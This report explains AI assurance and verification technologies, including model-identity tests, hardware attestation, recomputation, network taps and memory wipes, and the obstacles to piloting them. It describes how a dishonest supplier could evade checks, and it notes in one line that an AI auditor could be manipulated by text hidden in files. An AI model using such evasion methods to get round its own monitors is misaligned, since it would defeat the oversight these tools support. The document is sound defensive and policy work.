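# Moving AI Assurance Technologies from Proof of Concept to Real-World Pilots

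## What AI assurance technologies do, and how a pilot differs from a demonstration

AI assurance is the practice of measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system deserves trust for a stated purpose. This definition follows *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a market survey by Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The survey estimated that 524 firms in the country sell some kind of assurance, including advice, training and technical tools. An assurance technology is a tool that produces checkable evidence for a claim about an AI system, its hardware or its use. Researchers have shown many such tools working in a laboratory, but far fewer have been through a trial in which a real decision by a buyer or regulator depended on the result.

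Suppose a ministry buys an AI service to draft replies to letters about pensions. A foreign company runs the service from a data centre abroad. Before signing, the ministry had an independent laboratory test the model, and it passed. Months later, an official wants to know whether the service still uses the model that the laboratory tested. The official can see only the text that goes in and the text that comes out. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), a paper on identifying models from their answers, points out that nothing in this exchange proves which model replied. The company could have switched to an older version, a smaller model, or a quantized copy, which stores the model's numbers at lower precision and costs less to run.

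The worry has some basis. *One Token Is Enough* cites an audit by Gao and colleagues, which found that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave outputs statistically incompatible with the reference weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, examined "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers of access to well-known models. Of the 24 endpoints they checked, 11 failed an identity test, and the accuracy of Google's Gemini-2.5-flash on a medical benchmark fell from 83.82% through the official service to about 37% through the resellers. A ministry would not normally buy from a shadow API, so these are not failure rates for ordinary procurement. But they show that a service can differ greatly from its label while people continue to use it, as 187 academic papers had relied on the resellers. This can also happen without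 bad faith. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, describe a bug at Anthropic that degraded the company's own service for weeks before anyone caught it.

### Prover, verifier and relying party

In the ministry's case, the company is the prover. It claims, roughly, that the ministry's requests go to the model that the laboratory tested, and it supplies evidence for this. The verifier, which might be the same laboratory or a technical unit inside government, checks the evidence. The relying party, here the ministry's contract manager, acts on the verifier's result and can pay the invoice, ask questions or suspend the service.

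*RFC 9334*, an Internet Engineering Task Force architecture document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes the same scheme for checking computers remotely, but calls the prover the "attester". The verifier uses one policy to judge the evidence, and the relying party uses another to decide how to act on the result. The document also distinguishes trust, which is a choice somebody makes, from trustworthiness, which is a quality of the system that evidence can bear on. One organisation may hold several roles, but if the supplier is also the verifier, the ministry is more or less back to taking the supplier's word.

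### Four families of technology

In behavioural testing, a third party sends prompts to the service, usually through ordinary customer access, and studies the replies. The result is a set of scores or a statistical judgement of whether the replies match those of a reference model. For the statistical judgement, *One Token Is Enough* asks an everyday question many times and compares the spread of one-token answers with the spread known for the claimed model. The British Standards Institution sells a fuller version of behavioural testing that also examines algorithms and datasets, according to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). The main advantage of behavioural testing is that the supplier need not cooperate. However, the relying party has to trust the tester's skill and independence, and has to assume that the tester receives the same service as everyone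 else. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, note that a dishonest company might recognise a tester's prompts or network address and respond differently. A supplier can also send only a fraction of requests to a cheaper model, a case that *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses. Honest suppliers also complicate the results when they change undocumented settings, which alters the replies even though the model is the same.

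Confidential computing means processing data in a hardware-protected area with encrypted memory, which the machine's operator is not meant to be able to read. Attestation is a signed statement from hardware about its identity and the software it is running. The chip's maker builds in a secret key and issues a certificate for it. As the machine starts, the hardware computes a hash of the software it loads (a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes) and signs that hash. The verifier then checks the signature against the maker's certificate and the hash against the expected value. The ministry needs these checks to cover the model as well as the software around it. In the system that *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes, the attested software contains the approved hashes of the model files and loads only files that match. The relying party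 must trust the chip maker and whoever examined the software, because a hash only becomes meaningful once it is tied to something like an audit, as the Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) argues.

Location verification checks that a chip is where its owner says it is. The inputs are the chip's identity key and an exchange of messages with servers in known places, where the delay of the reply limits how far away the chip can be. The output is a statement that a particular chip answered from within some area. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* describes a version in which the chip communicates with NVIDIA's own servers and is located about as accurately as other internet services allow. Owners could use such evidence to show that they still hold their chips and have complied with export controls. *Hardware-Enabled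 Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes this use. The relying party must trust the server operator and the protection around the chip's key, since anyone who copied the key could answer in the chip's place. Location verification does not identify a model, so it would help the ministry only with a different claim, such as that the chips serving its contract are in the agreed country.

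Recomputation means re-running a sample of the work that a supplier has declared. A log of prompts, replies and settings goes in, together with a trusted copy of the model, and the evidence is a measure of how far the supplier's replies depart from the verifier's. The difficulty is that two honest runs of one model often disagree slightly, because computers round numbers and the order of their sums varies with the load on the machine. Karvonen and colleagues deal with this by fixing the randomness. A language model gives every candidate for the next token (a word or piece of a word) a score; the serving software adds noise generated from a number called a seed; the highest total wins. When supplier and verifier share the seed, the noise is identical and over 98% of tokens match. Where a token differs, the verifier computes the gap between the two totals:

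δ = (ℓᵥ + T·gᵥ) − (ℓₛ + T·gₛ)

Here ℓ is the model's score for a token, g is the noise, T is the "temperature" setting that scales the noise, and the subscripts mark the verifier's token and the supplier's. If the totals are 12.4 and 12.3, rounding may well explain the gap of 0.1, but it is much less likely to explain a gap of 5. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and flags the batch if the average passes a threshold, set beforehand from runs it knows were done correctly. In the *DiFR* experiments, 300 tokens were enough to distinguish a model quantized to 4 bits from the proper version almost every time (an AUC above 0.999, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance).

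The relying party must trust the reference copy of the model and the place where it runs. Anyone can hold a copy if the model's weights are public, but if they are secret, the developer and verifier need computing facilities that both consider secure, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls "a tall order". Recomputation also covers only declared work. Baker and colleagues treat the search for undeclared work as a separate problem with its own methods.

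### Readiness levels

Engineers often describe a technology's maturity with technology readiness levels, or TRLs. The scale in NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)* runs from 1, where the basic principles have been observed and reported, to 9, where the system has worked successfully in actual missions. *Appendix VIII* from GAO, the US Congress's audit office, puts laboratory demonstrations at around level 4. The levels given below for AI tools are approximate.

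Level 3 requires experimental proof that the critical function works. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype for almost exactly the ministry's question. An auditor loads encrypted test questions into a protected area, and the developer loads an encrypted model. The tests run there, and the hardware signs a statement that binds the hashes of the model and the tests to the score, which is then published in a public log. When someone later uses the service, the protected area checks that its loaded model matches the logged hash, stops if it does not, and can sign each reply. The prototype worked on a small Llama model quantized to 4 bits. It produced 1.84 tokens a second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, against 202 tokens a second and $0.12 for the unquantized model on an ordinary graphics processor (GPU). Much of the slowdown and added cost comes from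 running on general-purpose processors, and Schnabl and colleagues think a production version on suitable GPUs could reduce the overhead to about five times. Because the parts ran together, a generous assessor might award level 4.

At level 6, a prototype handles realistic problems at full scale and connects, at least partly, to existing systems. The recomputation method in *DiFR* comes close to this level because it plugs into vLLM, a common model-serving program, and Karvonen and colleagues tried it in a small case study of outside companies serving a Llama model.

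The best example of level 9 is GPU attestation in Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service from NVIDIA for owners and users of its data-centre chips. Each GPU signs measurements of its own state, NVIDIA's servers compare them with reference values, and the customer gets a pass or a fail, daily or on demand. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reported in late November 2026 that, according to NVIDIA, the service covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Attestation works only on the two newest chip generations, however. The level 9 rating applies only to the claim that a GPU is genuine and its configuration has not been tampered with. The product has no comparable record of showing which model is running, which is the claim the ministry cares about. Because a TRL applies to a tool, a claim and a setting together, a supplier who quotes only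 the number omits most of what a buyer needs to know.

Published versions of the scale also disagree about level 6. NASA's table defines it as a demonstration in an "operational environment", while National Academies Press' *Appendix D Definitions of Technology Readiness Levels* uses "relevant environment" and keeps "operational" for level 7. The second wording is more useful for assurance tools because it separates demonstrations under the developers' control from use at a working site. A tool moves from the first to the second through a pilot.

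### Proof of concept, pilot and routine operation

A proof of concept demonstrates that a technique can work under conditions its makers choose. A pilot is a time-limited trial at an operating site, with real users and constraints, meant to inform a decision about wider use. In routine operation, the tool is part of normal work and people depend on its results.

| | Proof of concept | Pilot | Routine operation |
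|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Can the technique work at all? | Does it work at this site, well enough to justify wider use? | Is the claim true today, and is the tool still reliable? |
| Who sets the conditions | The tool's makers | The site, its users and its rules, within a plan agreed beforehand | Daily business, including suppliers' changes and any attempts to cheat |
| What a good result supports | The effect is real under the conditions tried | Extending the tool to similar sites and claims | Acting on the result, for as long as checks on the tool continue |

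*DiFR* tested recomputation in experiments where the researchers chose the models and simulated most of the faults. That is the right way to learn whether a method can tell one configuration from another, but it does not show that the ministry would catch a swap. The ministry's supplier may refuse to share seeds, its lawyers may object to sending pensioners' letters to a verifier, and accuracy can drop outside the laboratory for technical reasons. A pilot would run the method on the live service for, say, three months, and at the end the ministry would decide whether to write the check into its other AI contracts. A decision not to would still be a good outcome if the evidence for it is sound.

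Whether a trial is a pilot depends more on whether its results can affect a decision than on where it takes place. The Trusted Computing Group observes that a verifier has no effect on security if it only logs attestations that nobody reads; someone has to grant or withhold something based on the result. By the same reasoning, a trial at a real site is still a demonstration if no possible result would change what any official does.

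A successful pilot gives the ministry grounds to keep using the tool, but much weaker grounds for believing that the supplier will behave once the checking stops. Zhang and colleagues warn that an endpoint that passes their checks in one period may not be consistent in the next.

### Public bodies, imported AI and the buyer's position

In a public-sector setting, a public body uses or oversees the AI system and has to answer for the outcome to citizens, auditors and courts. For example, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes attestation for AI that helps assess applications for public grants, so that outsiders can audit the process while the model stays private. The paper points to a Microsoft Azure service with a publicly verifiable policy that lists the approved versions of the model, software and standing instructions.

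In an import setting, a country or organisation depends on AI chips, models or services supplied from abroad. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) borrows three levels of dependence from Hawkins and colleagues: the country where the computing happens, the nationality of the company providing it, and the nationality of the chip's maker. Moving the pension service to a domestic data centre would change only the first. With Fleet Intelligence, NVIDIA makes the chip, vouches for its key, supplies the reference values and issues the verdict. An importing government may accept this, but it should know that it is relying on one foreign company at every step.

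Most organisations buy AI rather than build it, as techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* notes. Unlike a builder, a buyer with doubts about a system cannot open the logs or inspect the model files. The buyer has to rely on a contract, which is hard to enforce without showing a breach, and the system's replies alone seldom show one. For example, a supplier can save money by substituting a smaller model. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) points out that a customer paying for a model with 70 billion parameters cannot distinguish it from a substitute a tenth of the size that happens to answer the customer's questions.

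Paperwork from the supplier does not close the gap. Of the four large vendors that Ansari reviewed, three offered tools for reporting evaluation results, but none of the three signed the results cryptographically, so their integrity depends on the reporting party's honesty. Asking for more access often fails too, because firms fear for their trade secrets or do not know what they can safely share, as the UK government roadmap records. A supplier can instead give the ministry evidence that can be checked while the model's weights stay secret. Partnership on AI's *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem* calls the aim "justified trust" and says it should extend to affected communities, in this case the pensioners, as well as to buyers.

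How far a buyer can rely on the evidence depends on whom the buyer is worried about. Ansari found that 15 of 20 mechanisms for governing AI in use already have a commercial technical basis, but that this readiness holds only when the company running the service cooperates. None was adequate against a highly capable state operating the service itself. A ministry can therefore do a good deal with existing tools if it is worried about a careless or cost-cutting supplier, but it cannot yet rely on them if it suspects that a hostile government is behind the supplier.

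## Technical reasons that working demonstrations fail at operating sites

A tool that worked in a demonstration can fail at an operating site for any of four reasons, and several often occur together in a pilot. The supplier may introduce faults that the tool's makers didn't plan for, the hardware is a mix that the operator has bought over several years, engineers update the software during the trial, and much of the data is confidential.

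### A stronger adversary

A supplier who wants to cheat can study the tool and design around it. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing*, a set of tests by a hardware engineering firm that works on AI verification, gives a small example. One way to record network traffic is to compute a short checksum of each message. CRC32, a common checksum, is very good at catching accidental damage, so it would have done very well in a trial with random errors. But the engineers changed a payment order from 1,000 to 9,000 and kept the same checksum by altering six characters of padding. A cryptographic hash prevents this because nobody can feasibly find two messages that share one, but it takes more computing.

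An attacker can also build a replica of the verification system, test attacks on it, and then use only those that worked, according to *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper by Cankaya from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The prover normally has physical access to the machine, which weakens today's confidential computing.

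Perfect security may still be unnecessary. Cryptographers use the term "covert adversary" for someone who will cheat only if the cheating stays hidden. Such an adversary won't cheat when the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss from being caught, exceeds the expected gain. Suppose a supplier would save £200,000 by substituting a smaller model but would lose £2 million in contracts if the ministry found out. If the chance of detection is above 10%, the supplier's expected loss exceeds the saving.

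This reasoning holds only if detection has consequences. Suppliers have little to fear if they can blame every mismatch on a faulty cable, but they will soon refuse to take part if the verifier treats every fault as fraud. The parties therefore need to measure how often innocent mismatches occur and agree beforehand how to investigate them.

### Recomputation that does not match exactly

In the *DiFR* experiments, 98% of tokens matched, but a verifier who demanded identical replies would reject nearly all of them. If tokens match independently, the chance that a 300-token reply matches throughout is 0.98³⁰⁰, or about 0.2%.

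Exact recomputation is harder on a busy service. Servers usually process several customers' requests together in a batch, and the batch size changes with demand. Batch size affects the order in which the chip adds numbers, and therefore the rounding. Researchers can replay one prompt at a time under fixed settings, but the pension service will have large batches on Monday morning and small ones at midnight. The verifier cannot reproduce the rounding without knowing the batch size for each request.

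One response is to tolerate small differences, as *DiFR* does. This is probably enough to catch a supplier who has swapped the model, but a hostile state could hide information in the tolerated variation.

The alternative is to record whatever influences the rounding. Cankaya lists the hardware model, the exact weights, the way the work is divided among chips, the software versions and the batch size at each step. Only the batch size changes while the service is running, and it is a single whole number, so logging it adds little overhead. Software can then use the record to imitate the original chip's order of addition. Cankaya has demonstrated this for Qwen3 4B, a small open model, but the emulator is a proof of concept that nobody has yet optimised for speed. Another system, Verde, gets identical results on several kinds of NVIDIA GPU by fixing the order of operations and calculating in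 32-bit precision. Commercial services often use lower precision because it is faster, so a supplier may not want to adopt Verde's method.

The operating system may split identical replies into network packets at different points, which changes the packets' hashes. Amodo Design calls consistent representation of traffic its most important open question. Cankaya reports that, in research awaiting publication, a custom networking program has produced repeatable packets across several machines.

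### Cost at full speed

The hashing tests also show how a sound benchmark can mislead. A 400-gigabit link, common between racks in AI data centres, carries about 50 gigabytes a second, or 595 million packets a second if every packet is the minimum size. Amodo Design first measured hashing alone on a 32-core server, with the data already in memory, and the SipHash function exceeded 400 gigabits a second at every packet size. When the engineers then sent real packets through a network card, none of the functions kept up with packets of 64 or 512 bytes. At 1,500 bytes, SipHash and another function, AES-GMAC, kept up, but SipHash needed 48 of the server's 64 processing threads.

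These fast functions use a secret key and were not designed to stop someone who holds it from finding two messages with the same hash. BLAKE3, an ordinary cryptographic hash, needs no key, but it kept up only with packets of 9,000 bytes. The speed a buyer should quote therefore depends on who will hold the key. In the MIRI design described below, the prover recomputes the hashes to check that the equipment is trustworthy, so it would need the key to a keyed function, and the faster results would no longer apply.

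Special hardware did not solve the problem. NVIDIA advertises 400 gigabits a second for a related cryptographic operation on its BlueField-3 network processor, but hashing on the card levelled off at about 162 gigabits a second. The advertised speed applies when the card checks packets as they pass through, and in that mode the software receives only a valid or invalid result for each packet. To return the hash itself, the card has to read each packet from memory and write it back, and the memory is too slow to do this at the advertised speed.

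Whether a large computing overhead is acceptable depends on how often the operator incurs it. The roughly hundredfold slowdown in the prototype by Schnabl and colleagues affects every user. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for showing that a computation was correct without revealing the private data in it, are also slow, but a verifier can request them for only a sample of requests. Cankaya cites a system that needed 803 seconds on one GPU to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens, which would be far too slow for every request. Cankaya calculates that 100 GPUs in a fleet of 200,000 could complete about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them passed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.03% of requests broke the rules. For a model 100 times larger, Cankaya expects each proof to take about ten times as much computation. The calculation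 leaves out the rounding problem. These proofs work with whole numbers, and nobody has yet shown that reproducing a chip's exact rounding inside a proof is practical.

### Mixed hardware and changing firmware

Operators rarely replace all their equipment at once, so a site may include older hardware that an assurance technology doesn't support. NVIDIA's attestation service, for example, covers only its two newest chip generations. If 400 of a site's 1,000 GPUs are older than that, a 100% pass rate applies only to the other 600, and a supplier could run the ministry's requests on the 400 that were not checked. The pilot's results should include the share of GPUs attested alongside the pass rate.

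Newer equipment can also lack a feature that a tool needs. Amodo Design found that NVIDIA's BlueField-2 has a circuit for SHA, a standard family of hash functions, but supports only 200-gigabit networking. BlueField-3 supports 400 gigabits but no longer has the circuit. A method that depends on the circuit will not work on BlueField-3, so a site with both cards would need two methods.

Firmware updates can also cause false alarms. Firmware is the low-level software built into a device, and any update to it, even a security fix, changes the hash that attestation reports. If the operator installs an update while the verifier still has the old reference values, every updated server fails attestation, just as it would after tampering. Officials who see this a few times may start to ignore failures. The operator may also delay security fixes to avoid failed checks, which is arguably worse.

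Firmware is likely to change during a trial of any length. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project by a start-up in a government-funded research institute, using two servers with eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs each. A separate module will verify the firmware before each server starts. Lucid aims to fix every serious vulnerability that the testers find, and each firmware fix will change what an honest server reports.

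The remedy is mostly administrative. The supplier can publish signed reference values before an update, and the verifier can accept both old and new values for a fixed period, say ten days, while the operator updates the servers. After that, the verifier should reject the old values, because the old version may contain a flaw that the update fixed.

### Evidence that the verifier may not see

In the ministry's case, recomputation requires a pensioner's letter and a model that is a trade secret, so the most useful evidence is also what lawyers and security staff are most likely to withhold. A demonstration that uses public test questions and an open model does not have this problem.

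Good security practice can also make auditing harder. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports on a workshop of about 40 people where encrypted traffic came up as a possible obstacle. Security Level 5, the strictest security standard proposed for AI developers, includes requirements for encrypting network traffic. A device that records encrypted traffic captures only scrambled data. Encryption also normally adds fresh random values, so encrypting the same reply again produces different data. An operator who wants to satisfy a later audit therefore has to keep the keys and random values as well as the traffic, and must then protect them.

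The verifier can avoid taking secret data off-site by installing its equipment in the prover's building and letting out only a short result. The prover then has to be sure that the equipment does not leak the secrets it handles. The required limit on the equipment's output rate depends on the size of the secret, so a limit that protects a model may not protect a personal letter. At 1,000 bits a second, a model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, would take about 250 years to leak, while a two-kilobyte letter would take 16 seconds.

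Restricting an AI auditor's answers limits how much private information it can reveal. In Agentic Witnessing, a protocol Cankaya describes, the auditor reads private files and may answer only true, false, unsure or error. Each answer carries at most two bits, so a thousand answers reveal at most 250 bytes. However, the protocol relies on confidential computing, and someone might manipulate the auditor with text hidden in the files.

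### The MIRI design, from declared workload to verdict

Cankaya's working paper combines several of these remedies in one system for data centres. The system is meant for an agreement between rival states, and Cankaya assumes that both have the world's most advanced hackers, so it is much stricter than a ministry buying a letter-drafting service would need. The steps are still easier to follow using a single pension letter as an example.

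*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a design that depends on network taps, devices that copy the traffic passing along a cable. The taps would go on every cable that carries information between a cluster and the outside world.

1. The letter enters a group of perhaps a few hundred AI chips over a monitored cable, and the draft reply leaves the same way. A simple glass splitter sends a copy of the light to a tap.
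2. The tap hashes the packets in groups. It has fixed logic and no software to attack, and it cannot tell which packets belong to the letter.
3. The hashes travel to the verifier through equipment that converts the light to an electrical signal and back, which removes anything hidden in the light. Both sides store the hashes. The prover also recomputes them from its own copy of the traffic, to confirm that the tap has sent nothing else. From now on the prover cannot alter its record without contradicting a hash that the verifier already holds.
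4. The prover keeps the traffic and writes a manifest, a list saying which hashes correspond to which job. The manifest is the declaration of what the chips were doing.
5. At some later date, the verifier picks hashes at random and sends them over a one-way link to an isolated set of computers inside the prover's data centre.
6. The prover supplies the traffic behind those hashes, the matching entries in the manifest, and the settings needed to repeat the computation, including the batch size.
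7. The prover, the verifier and a third party each have a computer cluster there that they trust, built from different components. Each cluster checks the traffic against the hashes and reruns the model. Fast AI chips do the heavy work, but a small, simple device withholds the claimed reply from them, so that a compromised chip cannot copy the answer.
8. Each cluster applies the agreed rules, such as whether the model is on an approved list, and they compare verdicts. If they agree, a short result goes to both sides. When nothing is wrong, it may contain only the hashes they checked.

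The process can also stop early. If the traffic is missing or does not match its hash, the prover has failed the check. If the rerun gives a different reply, the declaration may be false or there may have been a technical fault, so somebody has to investigate. If the clusters disagree, no result can leave, and this also triggers an investigation. A malicious device could disagree on purpose and leak one bit each time, so the parties limit how many of these disagreements they will accept.

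Cankaya leaves the content of an investigation out of scope, but a pilot has to cover it, because a contract manager who hears of a mismatch needs to know whether to keep paying for the service.

Random sampling reduces the amount of checking needed. About 3,000 checks with no flaws found support 95% confidence that no more than 0.1% of the records are false, regardless of the data centre's size, provided that each check would find any flaw present. But sampling covers only traffic that passes through a tap. An operator might try to send results out by radio or through the power lines, so the design also needs guards, sensors, filters and jamming. Cankaya considers it realistic to keep such hidden channels below a few kilobits a second, but much harder to eliminate them.

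The paper is a working draft for specialists to check for mistakes, and most of its parts include a list of open questions. The design as a whole is probably at readiness level 2 (a formulated concept), although some components are well ahead.

### From one rack to a data centre

Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that would combine some of these components, using network taps and the *DiFR* recomputation method on a rack of NVIDIA H200 chips. The company describes the pilot as work in progress, and its published measurements cover the individual components rather than the combined system. The pilot will be a larger demonstration, though still a worthwhile one, unless the rack serves real users and its results inform someone's decision.

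An operator could keep the half-finished results of a secret job in memory between declared jobs, and a memory wipe removes them. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes tests of this on a tray of H200s. The verifier sends a seed, which the machine uses to generate numbers that fill its memory. The verifier then asks for the contents of random locations and allows one millisecond for each answer. A machine that had kept other data in one of those locations would need to recalculate the missing number, which takes at least 65,536 hashing steps. Its processor can complete about 40,900 in a millisecond, so the answer would come too late.

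Scaling up from these tests, Amodo Design estimates that wiping the working memory of a tray of GB200s, a newer system, would take 43 minutes. Disks take far longer. A one-terabyte drive slowed sharply after the first 12 gigabytes, averaged about 4% of its advertised speed and took an hour and 35 minutes to fill. A GB200 system with 15 terabytes of storage could take more than 24 hours. If an operator wiped every machine once a week, each would be out of service 0.4% of the time if only its memory were wiped, and about 14% if its disks were included. The company plans to try writing to several disks in parallel and is considering data centres that keep storage apart from the chips. It had to correct its first published figures, which left out part of the security requirement. Readers should check what level of security any speed claim in this field assumes.

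Several problems appear only at large scale. The hashing method needs roughly one server, two rack units high, for each link. At 42 units per rack, a site with 10,000 links would need about 480 racks just to hash traffic. Amodo Design concludes that some verification plans will need FPGAs (chips whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture) or custom chips, but it has not yet tested these.

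Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, is more optimistic. Automated trading networks already use FPGA taps, and modern hash functions can run at 800 gigabits a second on mid-range FPGAs. However, according to the MIRI paper, no known commercial product does this hashing, and the German stock exchange installation the paper cites as a precedent had 60 devices. Data centres are also moving to links of 1.6 terabits a second, four times the speed used in the tests.

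Every tap has to be on the right cable, with no second cable bypassing it, and somebody has to check this thousands of times. Lucid Computing expects the number of devices and the assurance of their installation to be the hardest parts of scaling up. It also reports that a review of the field by Amodo found significant progress on the underlying algorithms, but graded the security of recomputation servers, the reporting of results, tap installation and physical security "not on track". Red teaming of recomputation, in which specialists try to defeat it, has not started.

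False alarms also increase with the number of checks. The MIRI design would screen millions of workloads a day. At one million checks a day, a false alarm rate of 0.01% would trigger 100 investigations daily, but a rack-scale test of 1,000 checks would probably produce no false alarms.

Training is harder to monitor than inference, the work of answering requests. A few hundred chips can serve a model by themselves, so taps at the edge of the group capture the prompts and replies. A training run may use a whole cluster, so either the monitored group has to grow to match or the taps have to handle the much faster links between the chips.

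### What remains to be built, and how long it may take

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways of verifying rules on large-scale AI. One relies on security features inside the chips, one on network taps, and one on sensors that measure properties such as power use. The others rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. The methods based on people need the least preparation, but it is unclear how well they would work. Baker and colleagues expect the technical methods to remain open to circumvention until research progresses substantially.

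Many technical problems remain unsolved. Researchers need a way to confirm that a finished chip matches its published design, and manufacturers then have to adopt more secure designs. Researchers also have to show that the traffic between chips, as recorded by taps, can reveal whether a cluster ran only the declared work. Recomputation needs tests that detect data and code a cheat has prepared to pass a partial rerun. Sensors will be of limited use until engineers can predict how much power the declared work should draw. Engineers must also build equipment, including taps, sensors, tamper-proof enclosures and small computing clusters that both sides can secure.

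Baker and colleagues name funding, pilot programmes and red teaming as needs common to the technical methods. It makes sense to run pilots first, then red-team the resulting systems, and only then manufacture in quantity. A pilot shows which claim the equipment has to support and what the site will allow. A system red-teamed before its pilot may still change afterwards. Manufacturing before red teaming is riskier still. A fixed-function tap is simple, which protects it from hackers but also makes it hard to repair, so a flaw found late could mean replacing thousands of devices.

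Harack, Trager and colleagues give the fullest estimate of timing in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort, and perhaps within a few years. New features inside chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's hardware. Devices outside the chips might take as little as several months to design, build and deploy. The full system would also need a neutral data centre that both sides have inspected, where checks could run without exposing either side's secrets.

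The estimate of several months looks like a best case. Harack and colleagues say that many questions remain about the difficulty, cost and time of installing network devices at scale, and the later hashing tests found no suitable cheap component. An estimate of a few years for a complete system fits the evidence better, if it is funded. Baker and colleagues also think that verification is achievable, but the two reports share an author, Miles Brundage, so their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams.

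Neither set of findings includes a price for buyers. Harack and colleagues refer to "major investments" in developing and installing the infrastructure. Cankaya sets a target of less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. For a $100 million cluster, that would be less than $10 million, and ideally less than $1 million. Cankaya thinks companies and governments would accept these limits, but no one has yet built the system within them.

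A pilot at one site can deal with many of the gaps on a smaller scale, provided that its staff recognise the symptoms.

| Gap | Symptom in a pilot | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger adversary | The tool finds every planted fault but misses one that a red team designed around it | State which adversary the result covers; combine independent checks; agree how to investigate a mismatch |
| Nondeterministic outputs | Honest replies fail an exact comparison, especially when the service is busy | Use a statistical threshold, or log the batch size and other settings that affect rounding |
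| Performance cost | Replies slow down, or the recorder drops packets at busy times | Test with live traffic; check a random sample; move hashing to dedicated hardware |
| Mixed or older hardware | The pass rate is high, but many machines never produced evidence | Report coverage beside the pass rate; add external devices, or restrict the contract to supported machines |
| Firmware updates | Many machines fail together on the morning after maintenance | Publish signed reference values in advance; accept old and new values for a short, fixed period |
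| Confidentiality rules | The verifier receives summaries, or encrypted records that nobody can open | Run the checks inside the supplier's site and release only a short, agreed result; settle who keeps the keys |
| Growth from one rack to a full site | Equipment, inspections and false alarms increase faster than staff can handle | Estimate devices and alarms for the full site before expanding; finish red teaming before ordering in quantity |

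## Why buyers, suppliers and funders do not move first

Engineers already know how to close some of these technical gaps, for example by logging batch sizes or publishing reference values before a firmware update. But somebody has to pay for the work, and each party that could pay has a reason to wait for another to pay first.

### How the waiting works

In the ministry's case, the sequence might run like this:

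1. The contract manager would like proof of which model drafts the letters, but no supplier offers it. A tender that demanded it might attract no bids, so the manager leaves it out.
2. The supplier's product team reads the tender, sees no demand for such proof, and spends its budget on features that buyers do ask for.
3. A standards committee looks for established practice to write down, finds a few prototypes that measure different things, and waits.
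4. The next contract manager finds neither a product to buy nor a standard to cite, and leaves the requirement out again.

A worthwhile feature can go unbuilt even though everyone is acting sensibly. Suppose adding signed evidence of the model's identity would cost the supplier £600,000, and twelve public bodies would each pay £80,000 for it. Together they would pay £960,000, so the feature is worth building. But only one of them, the ministry, has a tender out, and the supplier would lose £520,000 if it built the feature for the ministry alone. It would need eight buyers to make a profit, and the other eleven bodies have not committed to buying.

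The ministry could run a pilot to find out whether the evidence is useful. Say the pilot costs £250,000 and saves the ministry £100,000 on its next contract. The other eleven bodies can read the results, which saves them £30,000 each. The total benefit is £430,000, but the ministry itself loses £150,000.

Standards committees and funders face similar problems. A standard would help every buyer compare products, but the committee would get little of that benefit and much of the blame if it chose a method that later failed. Competitors may copy a tool once an investor has paid to prove that buyers want it. Research funders don't need a profit, but they tend to reward new results, and making an old prototype work on mixed hardware rarely produces any.

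The British evidence fits this account fairly well. In its 2024 market survey, DSIT found both supply and demand below their potential. Buyers' poor understanding of AI risks and of the value of assurance held back demand, while assurers lacked information about new models and an established system for showing their own quality. Bourne and Leader's *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance*, a law firm's summary of government policy, explains that it is unclear what standard an assurer should meet because AI systems and the methods for checking them are still developing.

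There are some signs that this is changing. In June 2026 techUK, a trade body whose members include assurance firms, reported that investors were asking for assurance evidence before investing, insurers were considering it in decisions about cover, and procurement teams were starting to put AI governance into contracts. It gave no figures. Market forecasts are not much help either. DSIT's survey put the British market's potential at more than £6.53 billion by 2035 and a year later the UK government roadmap put it at £18.8 billion, but both figures depend on the obstacles being removed.

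### What the British roadmap has delivered

The roadmap, published in September 2025, is the government's main attempt to break the loop. It covers third-party assurance, in which an independent firm checks an AI system. DSIT identified four obstacles and chose an action for each.

| Obstacle | Action chosen | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality: buyers cannot tell good assurance from bad | A consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics, then set up professional certification | Consortium launched in June 2026; code in progress; certification to follow |
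| Skills: few people combine machine learning, law, ethics and standards | A skills and competencies framework | In progress |
| Access to information: firms fear for trade secrets or do not know what to share | A map of what assurers need to see, leading to guidelines | In progress |
| Innovation: assurers have weak incentives to invest and few places to do joint research | An £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund | New measurement centre under contract and launched; no grants to other organisations announced as of September |

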